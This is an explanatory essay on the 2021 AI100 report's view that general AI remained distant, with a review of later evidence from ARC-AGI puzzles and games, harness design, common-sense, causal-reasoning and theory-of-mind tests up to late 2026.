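# The 2021 AI100 report's judgment that human-level general intelligence remained distant

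## What did the 2021 panel say about general intelligence?

The 17-member panel that wrote *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* judged that the field was still far from producing fully general AI systems, and it named common sense as an important missing ingredient. The report came out in September 2021. It was the second from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that began in 2014 and publishes an expert report on AI every five years.

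Those 17 authors made up what AI100 calls a Study Panel, chaired by Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. Going by the biographies at the back of the report, eight members held doctorates in computer science, artificial intelligence or autonomous systems, and the other nine came from fields such as law, economics, sociology, psychology and philosophy. The panel was therefore not a poll of people who build AI systems, and AI100 never presented it as one. It did include specialists in analogy and causality, which both appear in its account of what machines lacked. Melanie Mitchell works on abstraction and analogy in machines, and Steven Sloman is a psychologist who works on causal reasoning. All 17 put their names to the whole document, but the acknowledgements mention "not-uncommon differences of opinion" that had to be negotiated, which may explain any mismatch between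 passages on the same point.

The committee that oversees AI100 gave the panel twelve standing questions and hoped that later panels would answer the same ones, so that readers could see what had changed. The panel answered the fifth question, on general intelligence, in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, which is about four pages long. The report also includes a one-paragraph summary of the answer near the front.

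The panel started work in the autumn of 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more than ten times as many as the largest language model before it. The panel discussed it in several of its answers. The technology clearly worked by then, but few people outside the field had used it. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought such models to the general public, was not released until November 2022.

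### Narrow and general AI

The panel began SQ5 with two goals that researchers have pursued since the start of the field, narrow AI and general AI. Narrow AI does well on specific tasks. General AI, which some researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), would have the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. The panel considered every leading AI application of 2021 to be narrow.

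The report's main illustration was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five in 2016. AlphaGo could only play Go. DeepMind's later programs learned without human games and with much less built-in knowledge of Go, and a single network design, AlphaZero, could learn Go, chess or shogi to expert level. The AI100 panel still considered these programs narrow because, although the training method was general, each trained program could play only one game.

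Whether a trained program has more than one use is a good test of narrowness, but the panel did not apply it to GPT-3. In SQ3, its answer about grand challenges, the panel wrote that language models could correct grammar, answer questions, write computer code, translate, and summarise long specialised texts. A single trained network could attempt all of these. AlphaGo was narrow because the trained program had only one use, and by that measure GPT-3 was already broader, even though it did some of the jobs badly. The panel instead credited such models with state-of-the-art "narrow AI performance". That description is not exactly wrong, since GPT-3 had nothing like human flexibility, but a two-way split puts every system short of human-level intelligence in one category, and by 2021 those systems varied considerably in breadth.

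### The progress that the panel credited

Most of SQ5 describes progress, so the section is less pessimistic than its reputation suggests. The panel grouped this progress under three abilities: learning without human labels, learning many tasks without extensive retraining for each, and generalising from one task to another.

The older method, supervised learning, needs people to label examples, such as photographs of cats and dogs, and labeling large sets takes a lot of work. Self-supervised learning needs no labels because it hides part of an example and has the system fill it in, so the data already contains the answer. The panel's illustration is an unfinished sentence, "I really enjoyed reading your...". A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next. "Book" or "article" should get a high probability, and "coffee" or "bicycle" a low one. The training program then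 adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given a higher probability to the word the writer actually used. The standard penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. Over billions of predictions, the model learns grammar, some of the meanings of words and basic facts about the world, because all of these help it predict the next word.

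Self-supervised learning worked especially well with the transformer, a type of neural network that handles long sequences by giving more weight ("attention") to the parts that matter most for each prediction. The AI100 panel's example is the grammar checker in Google Docs. Older checkers could catch misspellings such as "thier", or use the neighboring words to spot the mistake in "I gave there dog a bone". The transformer version can flag a word because of another word nine places away. The panel thought transformers were a promising tool for more general AI because they accept many kinds of data, including text, images and protein structures, and because once trained they need little or no further training to do well at a difficult task.

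Learning many tasks is hard because a network that has learned one task tends to lose it when engineers train it on the next, a problem the panel called catastrophic interference. In one influential approach, engineers train a network on a variety of tasks so that it forms generally useful internal representations, which they can then tune to a particular task with only a few examples. This is a form of meta-learning, the use of machine learning to improve the learning process itself. Continual learning is a stricter problem, in which the system encounters tasks one after another, sees each of them once, and has to apply what it learned from earlier tasks to new ones without overwriting it. Some researchers had borrowed an idea from the brain and trained systems to switch areas of their own networks on and off, which protects what the network has already learned.

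The evidence was thinnest on generalising between tasks, which the panel defined as adapting knowledge and skills to new situations "with little or no additional training". The matching part of SQ5 covers reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, often in a simulated world, and learns from rewards. AlphaGo's only reward signal was winning or losing the game. For richer problems, programmers usually have to write rewards that suit one domain, so researchers had tried a reward that would suit any domain, called intrinsic motivation. The agent receives it for exploring somewhere new or for making a wrong prediction, since a wrong prediction means there is something to learn. Other researchers had agents build a model of their environment and practise inside it on imagined scenarios of increasing difficulty. These methods help one system learn several problems, but it is less clear that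 they help it with a new one, which is the ability the panel had said it was looking for.

The panel called these methods "only early steps". They had shown promise in restricted domains such as video games, but nobody had yet demonstrated that they would scale to the more varied problems of the real world.

### The missing ingredient

Then comes common sense. The panel called it *an* important missing ingredient, so it left room for others. It described common sense as an informal notion with several components that people mostly take for granted:

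- a vast amount of mostly unconscious knowledge about the world (that an overturned cup spills, say, which hardly anyone bothers to write down);
- an understanding of causality, meaning what makes events happen and what gives things their properties;
- an ability to see abstract similarities between situations, which is to say, to make analogies.

The AI100 panel wrote of the components that "AI systems still remain very far from human abilities in all these areas", but it gave no measurement of the gap. Its footnotes at this point cite research programmes on causal models, intuitive physics (the everyday grasp of how objects move and interact) and abstraction, and SQ5 does not compare machine and human scores on any of them. A reader in 2021 could not have worked out from SQ5 how big the gap was or what result would show that it had closed, so later researchers had to use their own tests.

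"Common sense" has two meanings in SQ3. The panel noted that some people use the term for the skill of extrapolating from a few examples, which takes broad knowledge and the ability to adapt it. The panel also used it in the ordinary way, saying that GPT-3 often produced language that defied common sense, especially in long passages or in conversation. A system could stop writing nonsense and still be poor at analogies.

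### Two versions of the condition about the physical world

Oddly, the summary of SQ5 at the front of the report does not mention common sense. It ends with the physical world, as the full answer more or less does, but the two endings differ.

In the summary, the AI100 panel wrote that AI systems "will likely remain very far from human abilities" unless they are more tightly coupled to the physical world. In the full answer, it wrote that without such coupling they "perhaps will never gain common sense or general intelligence". The second claim is much stronger, since a system can remain very far from human abilities for a long time and still reach them eventually, but "perhaps" expresses much less confidence than "likely". The panel did not write that AI would *likely never* reach general intelligence without a body, which combines "likely" from the summary with "never" from the full answer.

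Both versions are unclear because the panel never explained what counts as tighter coupling. A robot arm surely counts, and a camera feed might. A program that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages is interacting with something, though hardly with the physical world as most people understand it. Without a threshold, the condition is hard to refute. If a system with no body did reach general intelligence, a defender could always find some camera or sensor in its history and call that the coupling. Tighter coupling is also presented only as something that may be necessary, so there is no guarantee that a robot would acquire common sense by interacting with physical objects.

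SQ5 gives no argument for the condition either. The closest the panel comes is in SQ3's discussion of causality, which leaves it as "an open question" whether systems could get good causal models of sufficiently complex systems from text alone, without interaction. A likely reason for the doubt, which the panel leaves unstated, is that text mostly records what people noticed and thought worth writing down, whereas an agent that can act on its surroundings can see the effects of its actions. The report therefore presents the same idea variously as likely, as possible and as an open question. This may be because the drafting was negotiated, but that is a guess.

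The summary of SQ4, the question about human intelligence, also differs from the full answer. In the summary, the panel listed the nature of consciousness among the remaining mysteries and said that insights in these areas seem essential for building machines that people would truly judge intelligent. In the full answer, the panel doubted that understanding consciousness is necessary even for understanding *human* intelligence, and it called different kinds of insight essential, such as the study of collective thinking and new methods in neuroscience. For both questions, the full answer is safer to quote.

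### Understanding, generalisation and cause

Other answers include claims that support the one in SQ5, some of them more definite. In SQ2, on recent advances, the AI100 panel wrote that language models "do not exhibit deep understanding of the texts that they process", and that this fundamentally limits their use in many sensitive applications. The panel had some evidence for this. Models had reached superhuman scores on question-answering benchmarks (fixed sets of quiz questions), but the best of them did it partly by exploiting spurious correlations, which are accidental patterns in the test that point to the right answer without any grasp of the question. They still did much worse than people on questions that arose naturally. SQ12 includes a small example of the same limitation. Google Translate would translate both "the keyboard is dead" and "the keyboard is alive" word by word, while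 a person might wonder why only the first works as a metaphor.

In SQ3, the panel leaned towards the view that general intelligence would need something beyond scale, which was the main point of disagreement at the time. It acknowledged that the performance of the models it discussed seemed to follow a power law in the amount of data and the size of the model. Under a power law, each doubling cuts the error by about the same proportion, so the gains shrink in absolute terms but do not stop. One could read that as a reason to keep scaling. The panel reported instead that "many believe" major advances will need a capacity to transfer learning from a training task to a novel one. It thought a robust version of this would likely require combining symbolic reasoning, which works by explicit logic, with statistical reasoning. It also expected that more general machines would have to learn as people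 do, from small samples and by analogy.

The panel's sharpest claims are about cause and effect. Machine-learning systems find patterns in data, and a pattern can be reliable without showing what would happen if somebody intervened. A falling barometer goes with rain, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the AI100 panel held that the models of 2021 had only limited capacity to discover causal knowledge. They were very limited at predicting the effects of novel interventions and at working out how things might have gone under different conditions. "They do not know what is possible in the world," the panel wrote. It then made a stronger commitment than any in SQ5: to create systems significantly more powerful than those in use, researchers would have to teach them to understand causal relationships. Later readers can check this claim,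 because if much more powerful systems have appeared, either they have some understanding of causes or the panel was wrong about the need for it.

### No date and no probability

In SQ5, the panel gave no year or range of years for general AI, and no probability that it would arrive by any particular time. The closest it came was to use "likely" and "perhaps" about the physical-world condition. In the Conclusions, the panel repeated that AI was "still far short of the field's founding aspiration" of recreating full human-like intelligence, again without giving a date.

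The AI100 panel did discuss dated predictions on other subjects. In its annotations on the 2016 report, it cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that AI-driven taxi services would reach 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028. It also described an earlier prediction about self-driving cars, for 2020, as overly optimistic in retrospect. Perhaps that experience made the panel careful.

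In SQ5, "far" refers to a gap in ability. Converting that gap into a length of time requires an assumption about the speed of progress, which the panel did not provide. Readers could therefore agree with SQ5 and expect general AI within ten years or only after many decades, depending on how fast they expected progress to be. According to the 2021 annotations, both the 2016 and 2021 reports hold that artificial general intelligence does not yet exist, and the 2021 report adds an outline of progress towards it.

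### What the panel did not say about theory of mind

The panel did not include theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend and to predict their behaviour from it, in its list of missing abilities. People sometimes add it to the list, where it would fit well enough.

The phrase "theory of mind" occurs once in the 2021 AI100 report, in the caption to a picture of Hanabi in SQ4. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, so they have to reason about why a partner gave a particular hint. The panel reported that researchers at Facebook had reached state-of-the-art play by combining deep reinforcement learning with a "'theory of mind'-like search procedure". But it added that nobody yet knew whether strategies AI players had learned with each other would carry over to games with people.

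In SQ4, the panel counted the way people understand each other's intentions among the key mysteries of *human* intelligence. It suggested that sharing intentions, as team members do when they pursue a common goal, may require features that only humans have, including a certain kind of body with its needs and a certain kind of cultural experience. It also found "little fundamental progress" on rigorous models of shared intentionality, intentional action, free will and agency. These remarks are about cognitive science, which had not explained how people understand each other, and they are little evidence of whether a machine could learn to predict what people believe without such an explanation.

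The panel came closest to naming it as a hard problem for AI in a note about robots and social interaction on page 25 of the 2016 report. It judged deep social understanding to be, in all likelihood, a harder problem than getting a robot to grasp things, but added that social skill is easier to fake and that people are readily fooled.

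## Have AI systems since gained abstraction and common sense?

AI systems have mostly gained abstraction, as far as current tests can measure it. By late 2026 they were matching or beating people on puzzles where the best models had scored close to zero a year or so earlier. The evidence on everyday knowledge and causality is more mixed, and much of it comes from models that newer ones have long since replaced.

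### Abstraction in grid puzzles

The best-known test of abstraction is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A made-up puzzle of this kind, smaller than most real ones, might look like this, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

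```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     2 0 0         0 4 0         0 7 0
          0 0 3         0 0 0         0 7 0
          0 0 0         1 0 0         0 0 2

Output    0 0 0         0 0 0         ?
          0 0 0         0 0 0
          2 0 3         1 4 0
```

Most people will see coloured squares falling to the floor. In the test grid, the two 7s should land one on top of the other, so the bottom row becomes 0 7 2 and the row above it 0 7 0. Copying each colour into the bottom cell of its column also fits both examples, but it fails on the test grid because it merges the two 7s into one.

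Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help, and two or three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, not language or schooling. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's ARC competition, two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Those two were not typical, since people recruited online averaged about 64% on the public evaluation puzzles in a study by LeGris and colleagues (2024).

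Machines did badly on ARC for years. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, got about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. According to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the weaker version that OpenAI later released scored 53.0% on the original puzzles and 3.0% on a new set, also called ARC-AGI-2, whose rules take several steps to work out. The paper treated anything under 5% on the new set as noise. People also found the new puzzles harder, taking about 300 seconds each instead of 30.

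The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark remained difficult for AI systems for about a year and a half. In ARC Prize's contest, which limits computing power, the best entry scored 24% in 2025. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and three other teams passed 85%. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

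Some of this is surely practice rather than abstraction. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The Foundation believes that the leading models had seen a great deal of ARC data, perhaps including huge numbers of machine-made puzzles. If a developer trains a model on the solutions to millions of generated puzzles like these, any "new" puzzle will be close to one the model has practised. Faisal also reported that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, over ten times o3's score. That model is less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, so a fair amount of puzzle skill evidently does not require broad intelligence.

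### Games with no instructions

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly in answer to the problem of practice. It replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must experiment to learn what the objects do and how to win. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The official scores come from 110 private games, which the Foundation deliberately made different from the 25 public ones.

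The score depends on how quickly a player learns, measured in actions. If a good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap for models that are much faster than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that finishes only the first level, at human speed, earns 1/15 of the total score, or about 7%.

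The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that, for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. It does not mean that the average person would score 100%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues noted in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score by July was still only 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how ARC Prize ran it.

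### One model, two scores

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap between those two numbers to the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. Both runs used the same model.

ARC Prize described the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down and loses the rest of its reasoning. The other, the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer built. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses the record when it grows too long (compaction). OpenAI had argued for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), using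 GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – | ARC Prize Foundation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
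| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

For the panel's question, the adapted score seems the better guide, though ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage with the standard harness, which also gives the fairer comparison between companies. The adapter gives the model no information about the games, and a human player does not forget their reasoning after every move. GPT-6 Astra's results support this. As ARC Prize varied how much the model could reason, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. It seems that the model could nearly always work out the games and that the standard harness was largely measuring how well it kept notes.

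When a model uses a harness that people designed for these particular games, part of the credit for a high score belongs to the designers. The ARC Prize Foundation found that one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games by having models write each game's mechanics as a program and test the program against what happened in the game.

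With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, so it was not winning by trial and error. Its notes recorded the games' mechanisms as compact rules in a shorthand it had made up. This impressed even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it vindicating to see a model build symbolic models of its surroundings. This is close to the mix of symbolic and statistical reasoning that the 2021 panel had expected to be necessary. Marcus also wrote that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

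ARC Prize accepts a version of that caveat, acknowledging that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of real life. Outsiders also can't check how many similar games a company's model practised on before the test. The adapted run that scored 99.9% cost roughly $340 a game, against about $13 for a human tester. But the result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one company's model because an open system has also done well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a model with openly available weights, offline and on a single graphics card, and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The agents wrote confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses into files as they played, and Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

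### Right answers and intended rules

If the test grid in the falling-squares puzzle had only one coloured square in each column, the rules "squares fall" and "copy each colour to the bottom" would give the same answer. A solver using the second rule would then be marked correct without having the concept that the puzzle was meant to test.

Melanie Mitchell, who sat on the 2021 panel, has worked on this problem since. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents 160 fairly easy puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A solver that understands a concept should solve most of its ten puzzles. People averaged 91%. When Mitchell and two colleagues later gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and an example, it got 33%.

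In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) gave ConceptARC puzzles to o3 and other reasoning models and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their stated rules relied on surface shortcuts more often than people's did and captured the intended concept considerably less often. When the puzzles were presented as images, accuracy dropped sharply, yet many of the stated rules were right and the models failed to apply them. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning on text and understated it on images.

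The rule-by-rule comparison is good evidence against reading o3's ARC scores as human-like abstraction. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, partly because the rule a model or person states may not be the one they used, and partly because ARC-AGI-3 makes shortcuts less effective. A wrong rule that happens to work on level one will probably fail by level four, and every wasted action lowers the score. Repeating the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would still be useful.

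### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The panel described abstraction as the ability to make analogies, and the main dispute about analogy in language models began with letter puzzles. For example, if *a b c* changes to *a b d*, most people say *i j k* should change to *i j l*. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on such puzzles, on number grids modelled on a standard intelligence test, and on analogies between words and between stories. GPT-3 matched or beat the students in most settings without special training for the tasks.

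Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that the models were helped by familiarity with the ordinary alphabet, which appears all over the internet. They wrote puzzles with altered alphabets and showed the new order to both people and models. If *b* and *u* swap places, for example, the letter after *t* is *b*, so "move the last letter on by one" turns *r s t* into *r s b*. People did well on every version, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse when the alphabet changed. In a further study, Lewis and Mitchell found that the order of the answer choices affected the GPT models on story analogies, but not people.

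In *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued in reply that the altered puzzles also test counting, which language models of the time did poorly. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to locate the current letter in a list and count forward from it. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people.

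Both sides were partly right. The original result did depend on a familiar alphabet more than it first appeared, and the failure was at least partly one of bookkeeping. The later argument about harnesses is similar, since in both cases a model failed a reasoning test and then passed when it got help with something other than reasoning. But the letter puzzles are outdated as evidence about present systems. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has unfamiliar conventions that the player must discover without help, and the newest models can meet this tougher version of Lewis and Mitchell's challenge.

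### Everyday knowledge

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase, though the grammar stays the same. Pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed them as a test of common sense because the reader seems to need some knowledge of how trophies and suitcases work.

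Language models passed the test in 2019. Sakaguchi and colleagues, in *WinoGrande*, collected about 44,000 new problems of the same type and used them to train an existing model, which then scored 90.1% on the original schemas. Their own problems were harder because they had filtered out many that word associations gave away. In "the lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for example, the link between "lions" and "predators" is enough to give the answer. The best model scored 79.1% on the new problems, compared with 94% for people.

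*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and others, treats the schemas as a surrogate for common sense and does not conclude that machines have acquired it. Choosing the right noun for a pronoun was supposed to require everyday knowledge, but a system could learn to do it well while still making elementary mistakes elsewhere. The AI100 panel called common sense a missing ingredient in 2021, two years after models had passed the field's most famous test of it, so a high score on a similar test would presumably not have changed its members' minds.

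Intuitive physics is harder to learn from word associations. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested video models and people on simulated scenes, some possible and some impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. The scenes tested whether viewers understand that objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other. Infants grasp much of this early on. People scored almost perfectly, while most models scored at chance, or 50%. In mid-2025, this was a large gap in the kind of knowledge the panel had in mind. But AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to over 90% in about as much time as has passed since then, so the result doesn't show how well models understand video today.

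User reports suggest that AI systems still lack some common sense in ordinary work. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models by collecting such reports, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but understanding what a request leaves unstated is a large part of what people usually mean by common sense, and puzzle scores barely measure it.

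### Cause and effect

The panel left open whether a system could learn good causal models from text without interacting with anything. Early results were mixed. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. It got 97% right, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method, which used only the variables' numerical values. It also scored 92% on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. So text contains a lot of causal knowledge, and a language model can retrieve it, but these results don't show whether it can work out a cause that nobody has written about.

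In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could work out causes from statistical facts alone, with letters in place of familiar content. For example, A is correlated with C, B is correlated with C, and A and B are independent of each other. If no other variables are involved, A and B must both be causes of C, since any other arrangement linking them to C would make A and B correlated too. The researchers generated over 200,000 such problems, and 17 language models did little better than guessing. Extra training raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

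*Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) came closest to addressing the panel's question. The researchers trained simulated agents only to imitate recordings of an expert who experimented first and then used the results. When the agents could act for themselves, they ran suitable experiments and found causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. A language model could also learn such a strategy from a few worked examples with explanations. Text contains many accounts of people trying things and seeing what happened, so a system trained on it may learn how to find causes that the text doesn't state.

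ARC-AGI-3 now provides much stronger evidence that AI systems can predict the effects of novel interventions, which the 2021 panel had judged machines very limited at doing. A player has to press a key, see what changes, and predict what the next press will do in a world that no text describes. In one test where GPT-6 Astra could run code, ARC Prize saw it write a program to model moving guards and another to check its predictions against the game. The limitation the panel described has gone in small, deterministic worlds. But the panel's question about learning from text alone remains open, because the leading models also train on images and, through reinforcement learning, on the results of their own actions.

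## Have language models gained a theory of mind?

Since 2023, the best language models have matched or beaten adults on most standard written tests of working out what a character believes. They are less reliable at using what they infer to predict the character's actions or coordinate with a partner. The latest models shown to have this weakness are GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3. The 2021 panel did not list theory of mind among the missing abilities, but a system without it could hardly have the flexibility of human intelligence.

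### Where will John look for the cat?

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with a false-belief task. In one example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. He will look in the basket, because he last saw the cat there and has no reason to think it has moved. To predict this, the reader has to go by what John believes, even though the reader knows the cat is in the box.

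One right answer proves little, because a reader could get it by assuming that anyone who leaves the room is always wrong. Researchers therefore add true-belief controls, which are nearly the same story without the false belief:

| Version of the story | Where the cat is | Where John will look |
|---|---|---|
| Mark moves the cat while John is away | Box | Basket |
| John watches Mark move the cat | Box | Box |
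| Mark moves the cat, then phones John to tell him | Box | Box |
| Mark plays with the cat and puts it back | Basket | Basket |

The rule "John is always wrong" works only for the first version. "John looks where he left it" works for the first and last, and "John looks where the cat is" works for all but the first. Keeping track of what John has seen and heard works for all four.

### Kosinski's test and Ullman's alterations

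The cat story comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which the journal PNAS published in 2024. Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, gave eleven language models 40 new tasks, half about moved objects and half about misleading containers, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Each task had four versions like those in the table, plus four more with the two places or contents swapped. For each version, the model had to complete one sentence about the facts and another about the character's belief. It solved the task only if all 16 completions were right. Under this strict rule, a model that was right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would solve only about 72% of the tasks.

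Models from before 2022 solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo solved 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the average for six-year-olds across 178 earlier studies. Studies of children typically use more lenient scoring, so the comparison may understate GPT-4's performance.

The controls greatly affected the results. An early version of the paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3-davinci-002 solved 70% of the tasks and compared that model to six-year-olds. In the final version, with revised stories and controls, the same model solved 5%. GPT-4's score fell less, from 95% to 75%.

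Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, quickly replied to the early version. His paper, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), changed details of the stories in ways that reverse the right answer. In one story the popcorn bag is transparent, so Sam, who finds it, can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark had moved the cat to the box himself, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thought it was in the basket.

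Small changes like these make a strong test because most of the wording stays the same. On the standard story, a model that tracks beliefs and a model that repeats a familiar ending give the same answer. Their answers differ only when the familiar ending is wrong. Ullman compared this to a machine that answers 100 easy multiplications correctly and then completely fails at 213 × 261. It scores above 99% on average, but that failure suggests it memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

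Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few white swans don't prove there are no black ones. This is fair if the question is how often a model succeeds, but Ullman was asking *how* it succeeds, and a single well-chosen failure can help answer that. Kosinski's better objection is that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency, rather than because it can't reason about minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for this. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That would be a gap in common sense, which the 2021 panel did list, but it doesn't explain the mistake about Mark.

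On GPT-3.5, Ullman was mostly right, and Kosinski's own controls confirmed it. GPT-4 was a much harder case for the sceptics.

### GPT-4 against 1,907 people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) is the broadest comparison with adults. It used five kinds of test: false beliefs, irony, hints (a friend by a closed window says it's a bit hot), "strange stories" about, for example, misdirection, and faux pas. In all, 1,907 people took part, 250 of them in the main battery, and each model took every test 15 times. The researchers also wrote new items for the published tests in case the models had memorised the old ones.

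GPT-4 scored higher than people on tests of irony, hints and strange stories, and both got nearly everything right on false beliefs. GPT-4 did worse than people only on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't give enough information.

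Strictly speaking that is true, and the follow-up suggests that GPT-4 was being cautious rather than missing the point. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. They then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, to catch any model that always answered "didn't know". GPT-4 changed its answers appropriately. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta that had outscored people on the original faux pas test, did not distinguish these versions from neutral ones, so its high score probably just reflected a bias towards "didn't know".

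The team also gave Ullman-style alterations to 757 people, who failed on half of them. Ullman had assumed that anyone with a theory of mind could handle such changes. If adults also fail, a model's failure on the same items is weaker evidence that it lacks a theory of mind.

Street, Siy and colleagues reported in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that models have also done well on tasks involving beliefs about beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Bob wants Carol to believe.

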